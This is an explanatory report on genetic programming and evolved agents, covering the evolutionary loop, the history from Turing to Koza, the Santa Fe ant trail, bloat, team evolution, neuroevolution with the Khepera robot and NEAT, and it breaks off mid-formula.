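# Genetic programming and evolved AI agents: design, predictability, control and autonomy

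## Breeding software instead of writing it

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that keeps a set of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes new candidates by varying the ones it selects. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming. People have used evolutionary algorithms to fit formulas to data, design antennas and produce agents. An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions over many steps. Examples include a robot's controller, a program that plays a video game, and a language model equipped to carry out tasks on a computer. An engineer who breeds an agent writes the scoring rule and supplies the parts the search can build from. The search produces the finished design, and the engineer may have trouble explaining how it works.

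### The evolutionary loop

Versions of the method differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them run through the same loop.

1. **Initial population.** The algorithm generates a first set of candidates, usually at random.
2. **Scoring.** It tries each candidate on the task. A fitness function, which is the rule that gives each candidate the score on which selection acts, turns the result into a number.
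3. **Selection.** It picks parents, favouring high scores. Many versions leave some room for luck, so that a weak candidate occasionally breeds.
4. **Variation.** Variation operators make new candidates from the parents. Mutation changes one parent at random; crossover combines pieces of two.
5. **Repetition.** The new candidates replace some or all of the old ones, and the algorithm returns to scoring. It stops when a candidate reaches a target score or the computing budget runs out.

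None of these steps specifies how to do the task. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel give an example small enough to follow in full in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*. Their candidates were finite-state machines, devices with a limited number of internal states. When such a machine reads a symbol, it uses a table to determine which symbol to output and which state to move to. The task was to predict the next symbol in the endlessly repeating string 101110011101.

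The population held 100 machines of between 3 and 25 states, and a machine's fitness was the fraction of symbols it predicted correctly. To select parents, the algorithm compared each machine with randomly chosen rivals, counted a win whenever its fitness was at least as high as the rival's, and kept the half with the most wins. Each parent produced one child, which differed from it by three mutations on average. A mutation could add a state, delete a state, change the starting state, change an output or redirect a transition. Every five generations the experimenters revealed one more symbol of the string. Averaged over 50 runs of 750 generations, the score of the best machine climbed towards 100 per cent. Nothing in the fitness function specified that the string repeats every twelve symbols, but machines whose tables happened to fit the repetition predicted better and so stayed in the population.

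In some runs the mutation rates evolved too. Each machine carried numbers that set how likely each of its parts was to change, and these numbers also mutated. The self-adjusting versions seemed to improve faster, although Fogel and colleagues warned that their statistical tests compared successive generations, which were not independent. They also saw a practical benefit, since the operator no longer had to choose the mutation settings by hand.

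The simulated ants in *The Genesys System* are clearer examples of agents than a program that predicts symbols. Each ant had to follow a crooked, broken trail of black squares across a white grid, with turns and gaps that grew harder along the way. The first ants were generated randomly and could sense the grid and move around it, but they could not follow a trail. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population could do so almost perfectly. The graded difficulty of the trail probably helped, because an ant that managed only the easy opening stretch still did better than one that wandered off, so selection could favor it from the start.

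A run can stall when its population fills up with near-copies of one mediocre candidate that no small change improves. Practitioners therefore often repeat a run dozens of times, sometimes hundreds, before they get a very good result.

### Genotype and phenotype

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the inherited description in its genes, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from that description. In evolutionary computing, the genotype is the stored description that the variation operators alter, and the phenotype is the form or behaviour that the description produces when it runs. Fitness functions generally score the phenotype. For a simulated ant, the genotype might be a table of states and transitions, and the phenotype is the path the ant walks.

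The zoologist Richard Dawkins's biomorphs illustrate the distinction. *Evolutionary Computing* describes each biomorph as having a genome of nine numbers, each between −9 and +9, which a program named DEVELOPMENT turns into a treelike line drawing. One number controls the drawing's width, for example. With nineteen possible values for each number, there are about 320 billion genomes, so Dawkins cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of the drawings his own short program could make. A person looks at the screen and picks the drawing that will breed, without using a fitness formula.

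A small change to a genotype can have no effect on the phenotype or a large one. Redirecting one transition in a finite-state machine, for example, may change nothing if the machine never reaches that state, or it may ruin every later prediction. Evolved programs also tend to carry code that has no effect when they run, so two programs with quite different code can behave identically and yet be likely to have different offspring. Early researchers disagreed about whether to imitate evolution at the level of the genotype or the phenotype. Fogel and colleagues distinguish methods that model evolution as a genetic process, using operations on artificial chromosomes, from methods that try to keep each child's behaviour close to its parent's. They consider a strong link between the behaviour of parent and child crucial. If children behave nothing like their parents, a parent's high score is no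 guide to where to search next.

### From Turing to Koza

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing proposed a form of genetic search in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The report wasn't published until 1968, so it had little influence on the field that developed in the meantime.

In his published essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) returned to the subject as a practical problem. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day might take fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human in conversation, even if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the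 child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it corresponding to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment taking the place of natural selection.

Turing expected this process to be faster than nature's, partly because the experimenter need not rely on random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Systems in which a language model proposes the edits are closer to this idea than most of the systems built between Turing's time and theirs. He still wanted some randomness in the search, because a systematic search may have to work through an enormous block of failures before it reaches a success. Random trials can land anywhere, and where good solutions are plentiful, trying the same failure twice wastes little time.

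Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, while still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He used this contrast to argue against the view that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

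The first serious attempt to have a computer find its own programs went badly. In 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, used an IBM 704 to simulate a tiny computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The machine generated programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and recorded whether each one succeeded at a task such as combining two bits with a logical AND. For each location in the program, the learner favoured the instruction that had most often accompanied success. Friedberg reported limited success, but the procedure took about a thousand times longer than random guessing would have. In The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he compared his distance from the ultimate goal to the distance between noticing that paper sticks to a comb and discovering radio.

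Friedberg's scheme assigned credit poorly because it graded each instruction more or less separately, when an instruction is seldom good or bad except in combination with particular others. It also scored programs only as successes or failures, so a program that was nearly right got no credit. In a follow-up, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) compared the machine with versions that lacked the scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. That is a weak result, since even the improved machine did slightly worse than chance. They got better results when they split a problem into parts and took the parts in order of difficulty.

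Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, avoided the credit problem by selecting whole candidates. He began work on what he called evolutionary programming in 1960, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, a biography on the engineering-history site ETHW. *Intelligent decision making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1966) opens its summary of the work with "A computer replaces the Galapagos Islands". The populations were tiny by later standards. In the prediction experiments, three finite-state machines produced three mutated offspring, and the best three of the six went on to the next round. A machine that predicted six symbols in ten correctly beat one that predicted five. Each machine was kept or discarded as a unit, so nobody had to decide which of its transitions deserved the credit.

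Other branches developed separately. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, credits Ingo Rechenberg with evolution strategies, which he and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Germany in the 1960s for engineering problems in fluid dynamics. In their earliest trials, they used no computer and threw dice to choose the mutations. In the United States, John Holland worked on genetic algorithms, which he described in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He used large populations of bit strings that exchanged segments, imitating DNA recombination. He was more interested in understanding adaptation in general than in solving particular problems.

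Fixed-length bit strings are an awkward way to represent programs. During the 1980s several people, including Richard Forsyth and Nichael Cramer, evolved small programs with a branching structure, but Holland's former student John Koza established the method with his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. Koza represented candidate programs as trees, which can swap branches and still run. Most programmers had good reason to doubt that random changes could yield working code, since one misplaced comma can stop a program. Koza answered them with evolved solutions to 81 different problems, which his team had published over the preceding five years. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, defines the method as a technique for discovering computer programs automatically by Darwinian principles. In a foreword reproduced in the Genetic Programming Bibliography, Koza described the underlying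 problem as getting a computer to do useful things without instructing it step by step.

### A score instead of a slope

Most present-day AI systems, including large language models, are made by gradient training instead. This starts with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numerical weights *w*, and an error *E*(*w*) that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The new *w* equals the old *w* minus η∇*E*(*w*), where ∇*E* is the slope and η sets the size of the step. This requires an error with a usable slope. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, so the candidate can be a program text or a wiring diagram, and the score can be a count of games won or a person's preference.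 *What's Evolutionary Programming (EP)?* recommends the evolutionary approach where gradient descent is impossible, and for "rugged" problems with many solutions that are better than their neighbours but not the best. However, a score carries less information than a gradient. Turing had already pointed out that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments can learn no more from the teacher than the number of those signals allows. A score is one number per candidate, whereas a gradient has one number for every weight, and a large network has billions of weights. Evolutionary search therefore tends to need far more trials where both methods apply. The two methods are still similar in that nobody writes the finished design, and Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* treats evolution and machine learning together, as adaptive processes whose achievements surprise us.

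### What breeding leaves open

The designers of ordinary software are usually the people who wrote it. With an evolved agent, one person may have written the fitness function and another the building blocks, but a search that neither of them followed in detail found the arrangement that makes the agent work. It is unclear whether either of them should still be called a designer. It is also unclear how far anyone can predict what the agent will do outside the conditions in which it was scored. Turing wrote only that the teacher could predict the pupil "to some extent".

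Control is a separate problem. In Fogel's and Koza's experiments, the researchers set the rules by which candidates reproduced, and they could end the run at any time. Researchers have less control when agents edit their own code, and less still when success in an open environment determines which agents are copied.

Most artefacts are instruments whose only purposes are those of their makers or users. This report uses *technical subject* to mean an artefact that acts for goals of its own and not only as someone's instrument. The term is not standard in philosophy or computer science, and the definition leaves open whether such an artefact would be conscious or have rights. Being bred rather than written does not by itself make an agent a technical subject. People bred both the sheepdog and the seedless grape, but only the sheepdog can plausibly be said to have goals.

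## Genetic programming step by step

Koza stored his candidate programs as trees so that they would still run after a random cut or splice.

### Programs as trees

The expression (x + 3) × y can be drawn as a tree with the multiplication as the root, at the top. One branch leads down to the addition, which has x and 3 beneath it, and the other leads to y. Points in a tree are called nodes, and those with nothing beneath them are leaves. A computer evaluates the leaves first and passes their values upward. In text, the usual notation puts each operation before its inputs, so this tree is written ×(+(x, 3), y).

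An agent's program can have actions at its leaves, as in IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT), a program for a simulated ant on a grid. The root checks whether the square in front of the ant holds food. If it does, the computer runs the first branch and the ant steps forward; otherwise it runs the second branch and the ant turns right on the spot. Another function, PROGN, whose name comes from the programming language LISP, runs its branches in order. When the computer reaches the end of the tree, it starts again at the root and continues until the ant's time runs out, so the ant can repeat a behaviour even though its program contains no loop instruction.

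Every branch of a tree is a complete small program, so a branch cut from one tree still runs when it is attached to another.

### Choosing the ingredients

Before a run, the engineer chooses a terminal set and a function set. The terminal set contains everything that may appear at a leaf of the program tree, such as sensor readings, constants and actions. The function set contains everything that may appear higher up, such as arithmetic operations and conditional tests. Together they define a language, usually much narrower than those people use to write software, and the search can only find programs in that language.

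The lists should meet two requirements, closure and sufficiency. Closure means that any branch can go anywhere in a program. Koza, in *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, required each function to be well defined for any value that any other function in the set can return. In practice, types must match and nothing may crash. An IF that expects true or false cannot accept the number 7, so engineers often replace it with a function of four numbers that returns the third if the first is less than the second, and the fourth otherwise. To prevent crashes, they usually redefine division to return 1 when the divisor is zero, and a robot's MOVE to do nothing when there is a wall in front.

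Sufficiency means that the language can express a solution. The four arithmetic operations with x and a few whole numbers can approximate the exponential function, but no finite combination of them equals it. For most practical problems nobody can prove sufficiency in advance, so engineers rely on experience. A sufficient language can still be a poor one. For example, an ant that can turn only left can face in any direction, but each right turn takes three actions instead of one, so it may run out of time.

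### The first generation and its parents

A common way to create the first programs is "ramped half-and-half", which builds random trees with a range of depth limits. In half of the trees every branch reaches the limit, while in the rest branches may stop earlier. The search therefore starts with programs of various sizes and shapes.

The system then runs every tree, scores it, and picks parents. The most common method is tournament selection, which draws *k* programs at random and makes the best of them a parent. In a large population, a program that scores higher than a fraction *q* of the others wins a tournament it enters with probability *q*^(*k*−1), the chance that the other *k* − 1 entrants all score lower. It therefore becomes a parent at *k* × *q*^(*k*−1) times the average rate. Larger tournaments make selection harsher. In tournaments of two, the best program becomes a parent at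 twice the average rate and the median program at exactly the average rate. In tournaments of seven, the best does so at seven times the average rate and the median at about a ninth of it.

The result of a tournament depends only on which program scores better. An exceptionally good program therefore can't fill the next generation with its children, as it might if its chance of breeding were proportional to its score. However, tiny differences in score count as much as large ones.

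### A crossover worked by hand

In subtree crossover, the algorithm picks a random node in each of two parents and swaps the branches starting at those nodes.

An ant stands at (0,0), facing east, on a grid without edges where y increases southward. Food lies at (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and (2,2), so the trail runs east for two squares and then south for two. The ant may perform eight actions. Each step or turn counts as one action, but looking ahead does not count. The score is the number of pieces eaten.

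The first parent is IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, MOVE). It checks for food, then steps forward whether or not it finds any. The ant eats at (1,0) and (2,0), walks straight past the corner, and ends with a score of 2. The second parent is PROGN(RIGHT, MOVE). The ant turns south and steps to (0,1), turns west and steps to (−1,1), turns north and steps to (−1,0), then turns east and steps back to (0,0). Its eight actions take it around a small square, and it scores 0.

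Swapping the second MOVE of the first parent with the RIGHT of the second produces two children. One is PROGN(MOVE, MOVE), which walks straight ahead and scores 2. The other is IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT). This ant eats at (1,0) and (2,0), finds no food ahead, and turns right to face south. It then eats at (2,1) and (2,2), finishing all four pieces in five actions, and spends its last three actions turning on the spot.

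The decisive piece came from a parent that scored zero. That parent would never have bred under selection strictly proportional to score, and in a tournament of two it could win only against another program that scored zero. This is one reason to keep some randomness in selection.

The choice of nodes matters a great deal too. Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine ways to put a branch of the second parent into the first. Running all nine gives these scores:

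| Part of the first parent replaced | Insert whole second parent | Insert RIGHT | Insert MOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| First MOVE (food ahead) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second MOVE (no food ahead) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Two of the nine children improve on the better parent, three equal it and four score nothing. That proportion of improvements is high, partly because the trail is short and has no gaps. At the first gap, the winning child would find no food in any direction and spin until its time ran out.

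Subtree mutation works on a single parent. The algorithm picks a node and replaces the branch there with a randomly grown one. Mutation could also have turned the first parent into the winner by replacing its second MOVE with RIGHT. A common recipe makes about 90 per cent of children by crossover and very few by mutation, although an even mixture also seems to work well. Because more than half the nodes in a typical tree are leaves, an unbiased crossover would often swap only single leaves, so many systems choose internal nodes most of the time.

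### Koza's artificial ant

Koza's full experiment used the same ingredients on a much harder trail, the Santa Fe trail, which lies on a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges join. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (Wilson and Kaur, 2013) reports that the trail covers 144 squares, 89 with food and 55 gaps, and makes 21 turns. Some gaps are up to three squares long and fall on corners, where an ant that keeps going straight will lose the trail.

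Koza gave the ants the conditional test and PROGN, along with three actions: moving, turning left and turning right. Each ant had 400 time steps. Crossover produced 90 per cent of each new generation, and straight copying produced the other 10 per cent. Koza chose parents in proportion to fitness and used no mutation. The starting trees could be at most 4 levels deep, and trees made by crossover at most 15.

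In one run, a program that collected all 89 pieces appeared in the seventh generation. In the notation used above, it reads:

```
IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE,
  PROGN(RIGHT,
        IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, LEFT),
        PROGN(LEFT,
              IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT),
              MOVE)))
```

If there is food in front, the ant takes it. Otherwise the ant turns right to check that side, turns back if it finds nothing, and does the same on the left. If all three squares are empty, it steps forward anyway. This last MOVE lets it cross the gaps, using five actions for each empty square. The ant never looks behind itself, where it would usually find only squares it had already cleared.

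Most runs of that size failed. Over 111 runs with 1,000 programs and 51 generations, 43 per cent produced a perfect ant. Koza used the success rate to estimate the cost of a reliable result. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, then *K* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. To have a probability *z* of at least one success, one needs

*K* = log(1 − *z*) / log(1 − *p*).

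With *p* = 0.43 and *z* = 0.99, *K* comes to about 8.2, which Koza rounded to 8. Larger populations succeeded more often but also cost more per run:

| Population | Runs that succeeded | Runs needed for about 99% | Programs scored in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 8 | 408,000 |
| 2,000 | 67% | 4 | 408,000 |
| 4,000 | 81% | 3 | 612,000 |

Doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore did not reduce the total computation needed for a reliable result, and doubling it again to 4,000 increased it. Running the 408,000 programs took about six hours on a workstation of the time.

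The ants in the earlier Genesys work were finite-state machines coded as 453-bit strings, and they needed far more trials. Koza describes a run with 65,536 strings and 200 generations, or about 13 million trials, that took ten hours on a parallel supercomputer. The comparison isn't fair, though, because those ants had only 200 time steps, half of what Koza allowed, and according to Wilson and Kaur they ran a different course, the John Muir trail.

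A better test is whether genetic programming beats methods that need less computation to search the same set of trees. Wilson and Kaur summarise earlier work on the Santa Fe trail in which several versions of genetic programming, along with hill climbing and simulated annealing, did not do much better than random search. Hill climbing keeps a single candidate and accepts changes that improve it, and simulated annealing also accepts some that make it worse. The earlier work attributed the difficulty to a rugged landscape of scores, with many peaks separated by deep valleys. It also found no sign that genetic programming was assembling good ants from pieces of above-average fitness, although such assembly is the usual explanation of why crossover should help.

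Wilson and Kaur think the landscape is more orderly than that. They generated 90,000 random programs and looked at what each one did when there was no food nearby, since more than 90 per cent of the grid is empty. Programs with a long response to emptiness wandered almost at random, while those with a short response repeated it in a regular pattern, and most of these circled the same few squares. The high scorers were mostly programs whose response was short but did not lead them in circles. Koza's ant fits this description, because its response to emptiness is four turns that cancel out, followed by a step. Wilson and Kaur then designed a crossover around these responses and a modified function set, and needed less computation than most published work. Their results suggest that ordinary crossover was cutting the programs in unhelpful places. Koza's experiment showed that an evolutionary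 search can find a short and sensible agent program that nobody wrote, but it's weak evidence that crossover is a good way to find one.

Most later studies allowed the ant 600 steps instead of 400, so their success rates can't be compared with Koza's. The discussion of predictability covers whether an ant evolved on one trail can follow another.

Koza's measure of effort can also be used to compare agent designs. Spector, in *Automatic Programming of Agents by Genetic Programming*, reports 1,709 runs on Wumpus World, a grid in which an agent must find gold while avoiding pits and a monster, which it can detect only from breezes and smells in neighbouring squares. For a reliable result, the search had to process about 1.71 million programs when agents had no memory, 2.1 million when each had its own memory, and about 1.39 million when they had "culture", a store that agents could pass on.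 A private memory gives an agent strictly more abilities, but it also gives the search more ways to go wrong, and here the second effect seems to have been larger.

### Bloat

Evolved trees tend to grow. Some growth is useful, since a harder task may need a longer program, but trees often keep growing after their scores stop improving. Practitioners call this bloat. *Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) demonstrated it with the Santa Fe ant.

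Programs grow partly because a good program generally has many more long equivalents than short ones. In the winning ant from the small example, IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT), MOVE can be replaced with IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, Z), where Z is any tree. The computer reaches the inner test only when the outer test has just found food, so it never runs Z. There are infinitely many choices of Z, and they all give the same behaviour and score. Once improvements become rare, selection mostly keeps children that only match their parents' scores, and most of the programs that do so are long.

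Dead code may also protect a program's offspring from damage by crossover. A crossover inside Z leaves the ant's behaviour unchanged, so a parent with a large Z is more likely to have children that perform as well as it does, even though Z does not improve the parent's own performance.

Other useless code does run. One of Spector's examples asks for a formula that matches *x*³ − 0.2 at ten values of *x* from 0 to 0.9, with the four arithmetic operations as functions and only *x* and 0.1 as terminals. The best programs from five generations of the run, simplified by hand, are:

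| Generation | Nodes in the tree | What the tree computes | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.1*x*²/(1 − *x*²) − 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 7 | *x*² − 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 15 | *x*³ − 0.1*x* − 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 51 | *x*² − 0.2*x* − 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 9 | *x*³ − 0.2 | 0 |

The tree from generation 12 has 51 nodes and computes an ordinary quadratic. Twenty-three of the nodes serve only to produce the number 1. They build a complicated expression that equals zero, then divide 0.1 by it, and the rule that makes division safe returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Using the safety rule as a source of constants would have surprised an engineer, but nothing in the set-up forbade it. This isn't bloat in the strict sense, because the score was still improving. The run went on to find an exact answer with nine nodes, though many runs don't find one like it.

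Bloat slows an experiment because the computer has to run the trees. The time an experiment takes is roughly proportional to the product of the number of runs, the number of generations, the population size, the average tree size and the number of test cases. If the trees become ten times larger, the experiment takes about ten times as long.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of levels in a tree. Koza used a limit of 15, and Spector used 17. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty *c* from the score for every node. On the small trail, the winning ant then scores 4 − 3*c*, while a program with the single instruction MOVE eats two pieces and scores 2 − *c*. If *c* is greater than 1, selection favors the MOVE program, even though it can't turn. A gentler rule is to favor the smaller program only when two scores are equal. Some mutations also shrink a tree directly, for example by replacing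 a branch with a piece of itself.

Controlling the size of mutations isn't enough to prevent bloat in a population. In later experiments on the ant, hill climbing and simulated annealing did not bloat when mutation left program length unchanged on average, but a population-based search did. Every remedy also has a drawback, because a search may need to pass through a large, clumsy program to reach a neat one, as Spector's run did.

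### Evolving a team

When several agents have to work together, the fitness function usually scores the whole team, so the score doesn't show how much each member contributed. The engineer has to decide whether to evolve one program that every member runs or a separate program for each.

Pursuit problems are a standard test. *The Evolution of Agents* (Qureshi, 2001) uses a version in which four predators chase one prey across a grid whose edges usually join. Agents can move only up, down, left or right, and the predators win when they occupy all four squares next to the prey. Taking the shortest route to the prey isn't enough, because two predators may try to enter the same square or block each other by trying to swap places, and one of them has to go round to the far side.

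Qureshi evolved teams of four identical programs, teams of four different ones, and mixtures in between. In further experiments, the agents had rules for settling conflicts over squares, or could send each other signals. The evolved teams coordinated their movements and resolved conflicts, and agents that could communicate evolved both what to send and how to use it. Qureshi also bred new agents to fit into an existing group, which is closer to how most software is deployed. These experiments show that such teams can evolve in a small simulated world. The thesis discusses at length the computation needed to score the teams, and considers reducing it by measures such as abandoning hopeless trials early and testing on a sample of cases. It also presents readable programs as an advantage over neural networks, a claim examined in the section on what engineers specify.

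Luke and Spector (1996), in *Evolving Teamwork and Coordination with Genetic Programming*, compared ways of breeding teams of simulated lions that hunted a gazelle. In some teams, every lion ran the same program. In others, each lion had its own program, which could breed either with the program of any lion in another team or only with that of the lion in the corresponding position. Among teams with distinct programs, restricted breeding did better than free breeding. A plausible reason is that a lion specialised in one role gains little from the code of a lion in another. Lions that could refer to particular teammates by name also did better than lions that could sense teammates only by their relation to the lion itself, such as the nearest one.

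Opponents can evolve too. In what Koza calls co-evolution, two populations evolve, and each program's fitness is its result against every member of the other population. The engineer does not have to supply a good opponent. But fitness becomes relative, so an unchanged program's fitness can fall because its opponents have improved.

Evolved teams have also competed outside their makers' own simulations. In 1997, Sean Luke and others entered a team of soccer programs they had evolved in the simulation league of RoboCup, the robot soccer competition. The programs had evolved to spread out over the field, pass, defend the goal and leave the ball to a better-placed teammate. They won their first two matches against hand-coded teams.

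### Linear, Cartesian and tangled programs

Trees are only one way to store a program, and the alternatives change what a crossover or mutation can do.

**Linear genetic programming** stores a program as a list of instructions, much like the machine code that processors run. An instruction might add the contents of two memory slots, called registers, and put the result in a third. Crossover swaps stretches of instructions between two programs. A linear program can save a result in a register and reuse it, whereas a tree has to repeat the calculation. Linear programs can also run very fast, because they need little or no translation.

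**Cartesian genetic programming** uses a fixed number of nodes, traditionally laid out on a grid, and describes each with a few whole numbers. One number specifies the node's function, and the others identify the earlier nodes that supply its inputs. The program is a graph, so several later nodes can use the result of one calculation. Nodes that don't lead to an output have no effect, but they continue to mutate, and a later mutation can connect them. The genotype can't grow, which prevents the ordinary kind of bloat. Most Cartesian systems rely on mutation, with little or no crossover, and often use a single parent and a few children in each generation.

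**Tangled program graphs**, which Stephen Kelly and Malcolm Heywood introduced in 2017, combine programs into an agent by grouping them in teams. Each program in a team reads the observation, such as the screen of a video game, and computes a number called a bid. The program with the highest bid is attached either to an action, which the agent performs, or to another team, where the bidding starts again. Evolution changes both the programs and the attachments, so a team that works well can become a component of a larger agent. An agent may end up with hundreds of programs, but for each observation it runs only those in the teams it visits. Each decision therefore takes little computation, and different parts of the graph can specialise in different situations.

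Spector's "autoconstructive evolution" goes further and lets the programs make their own children. The variation operators, which engineers normally set, then evolve along with the programs.

### Human-competitive results

During the 1990s Koza began asking whether genetic programming could match human performance on problems people cared about. He called a result "human-competitive" if it met an outside standard, such as equalling a patented invention, deserving publication in its own right, or performing comparably to human entrants in a contest. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results. Since 2004 an annual competition, the "Humies", has awarded cash prizes for human-competitive results produced by any kind of evolutionary computation.

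The standard is sensible because it doesn't depend on how impressed the researchers are with their own system. Many of the results were electronic circuits and controllers, some of which reproduced the function of earlier patented inventions. The circuits are good evidence that evolution can find designs a skilled engineer would recognise as inventive. The tally is less informative about how often evolution succeeds, since nobody counted the failed attempts in the same way, and people had to choose the problem, components and simulator each time.

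Few of the 76 were agents. The list included the 1997 soccer team and another evolved team that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs in 1998. The method suits circuits better because a simulator can measure how closely a filter's output matches its specification, and the filter will usually face much the same signals in use. An agent's own actions affect what it encounters next, so a small early error can lead it into situations that no test covered.

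### Genetic programming and deep reinforcement learning

The main alternative to breeding agents is now deep reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts the weights of an agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because deep reinforcement learning uses gradients, it usually learns more from each trial than an evolutionary search does.

Kelly and Heywood used tangled program graphs to evolve agents that played a range of Atari video games. The agents' scores were broadly comparable to those of DeepMind's deep Q-network, which had made deep reinforcement learning famous two years earlier. The evolved agents used far less computation per decision and needed no specialised hardware. But stronger systems soon replaced the deep Q-network as the standard for comparison, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded a human benchmark on all 57 games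 in the usual set.

In 2026, deep reinforcement learning is still more common for agents that work from camera images, control bodies with many joints, or use language. Genetic programming is more attractive when an agent has a few meaningful inputs and must run on a cheap processor, or when the score has no usable gradient. A formula with twenty nodes may be enough for a thermostat or a simple vehicle controller. Random changes to a tree become less likely to help as the program grows, which is a serious problem for an agent that needs thousands of lines of code. Some newer systems address this by having a language model write the changes.

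## Evolving neural networks that act

Neuroevolution is the use of evolution to set a neural network's weights, its structure or both. A random edit to a program tree often ruins the program, but a small change to one of a network's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. A child network therefore tends to score about as well as its parent.

A network that controls an agent consists of nodes joined by connections. Input nodes receive sensor readings, and output nodes set actions such as the speed of a wheel. A node multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function that keeps the output within a limited range. The simplest genotype is a list of the weights. Mutation adds small random numbers to some of them, and crossover takes part of the list from each parent. An algorithm can also store and mutate which nodes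 exist and which of them are connected.

### A robot in a corridor

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole evolutionary process on a physical robot, when nearly all such work took place in simulation. Their robot, Khepera, was round, two-wheeled and 55 millimetres across, with six infrared proximity sensors on one side and two on the other. It drove around a ring-shaped corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. The experimenters fixed the network's wiring and evolved only about twenty numbers. Eight sensor inputs fed two motor outputs, and the outputs also fed back into the output layer, so the robot's last action influenced its next one.

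The fitness function was

Φ = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*),

where *V* is the average speed of the wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their signed speeds, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A robot scores well by moving fast, in a straight line and away from walls. Because the three factors multiply, a very bad result on one cancels the others. A robot spinning on the spot has fast wheels, but they turn in opposite directions, so Δ*v* is 1 and the score is 0.

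Each of the 80 networks in a generation controlled the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each. Between trials the program drove the wheels at random for five seconds, so that the previous network's final position would not help or hinder the next one. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours. By around the fiftieth generation, the best networks were completing laps without touching the walls.

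The formula did not specify a cruising speed, but the best robots peaked at 48 millimetres per second out of a possible 80, even when the experimenters continued the run to 200 generations. The sensors updated only once per action, and at full speed a robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings, in a corridor that in places left about 12 millimetres on either side of it. The formula also rewarded driving in either direction equally, but in every run the successful robots drove with the six-sensor side first, because those that drove the other way got stuck in corners and left no descendants.

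Floreano and Mondada compared the evolved networks with a simple hand-designed controller, which stalled whenever matching sensors on its left and right gave equal readings. The best evolved networks avoided stalling by using the feedback between their outputs. They also coped with new objects, different lighting and other robots of the same model. However, the task was easy and had a known solution, and people had chosen the body, the wiring and the formula. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, relaxed some of those constraints. The robot evolved the habit of returning periodically to a battery charger, guided by an internal map that nobody had designed.

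### NEAT and the growth of wiring

With fixed wiring, the engineer has to guess how large a network the task needs. Letting the wiring evolve avoids this guess but makes crossover harder. Suppose a network has three hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and outputs) that perform functions A, B and C, in that order. Another network has the same nodes in the order C, B, A. The two networks behave identically, but crossing them can produce C, B, C, which has lost A. A network with *n* hidden nodes has *n*! equivalent orderings, and networks with different wiring are even harder to match up.

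*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced a solution called NEAT. Each connection in NEAT is a gene that lists the two nodes it joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. When a mutation creates a new connection, the program gives it the next unused number, and every inherited copy keeps that number. Two genes with the same number therefore come from the same original mutation, so crossover can line them up. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random and the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

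One kind of structural mutation joins two unconnected nodes. Another inserts a new node into an existing connection. This second mutation disables the old connection, gives the connection into the new node a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight, so the network behaves almost as it did before.

New structure still tends to lower a network's score until its weights have adjusted. To give it time, NEAT divides the population into species and lets networks compete mainly within their own. It measures the distance between two networks as

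δ = *c*₁*E*/*N* + *c*₂*D*/*N* + *c*₃*W*.

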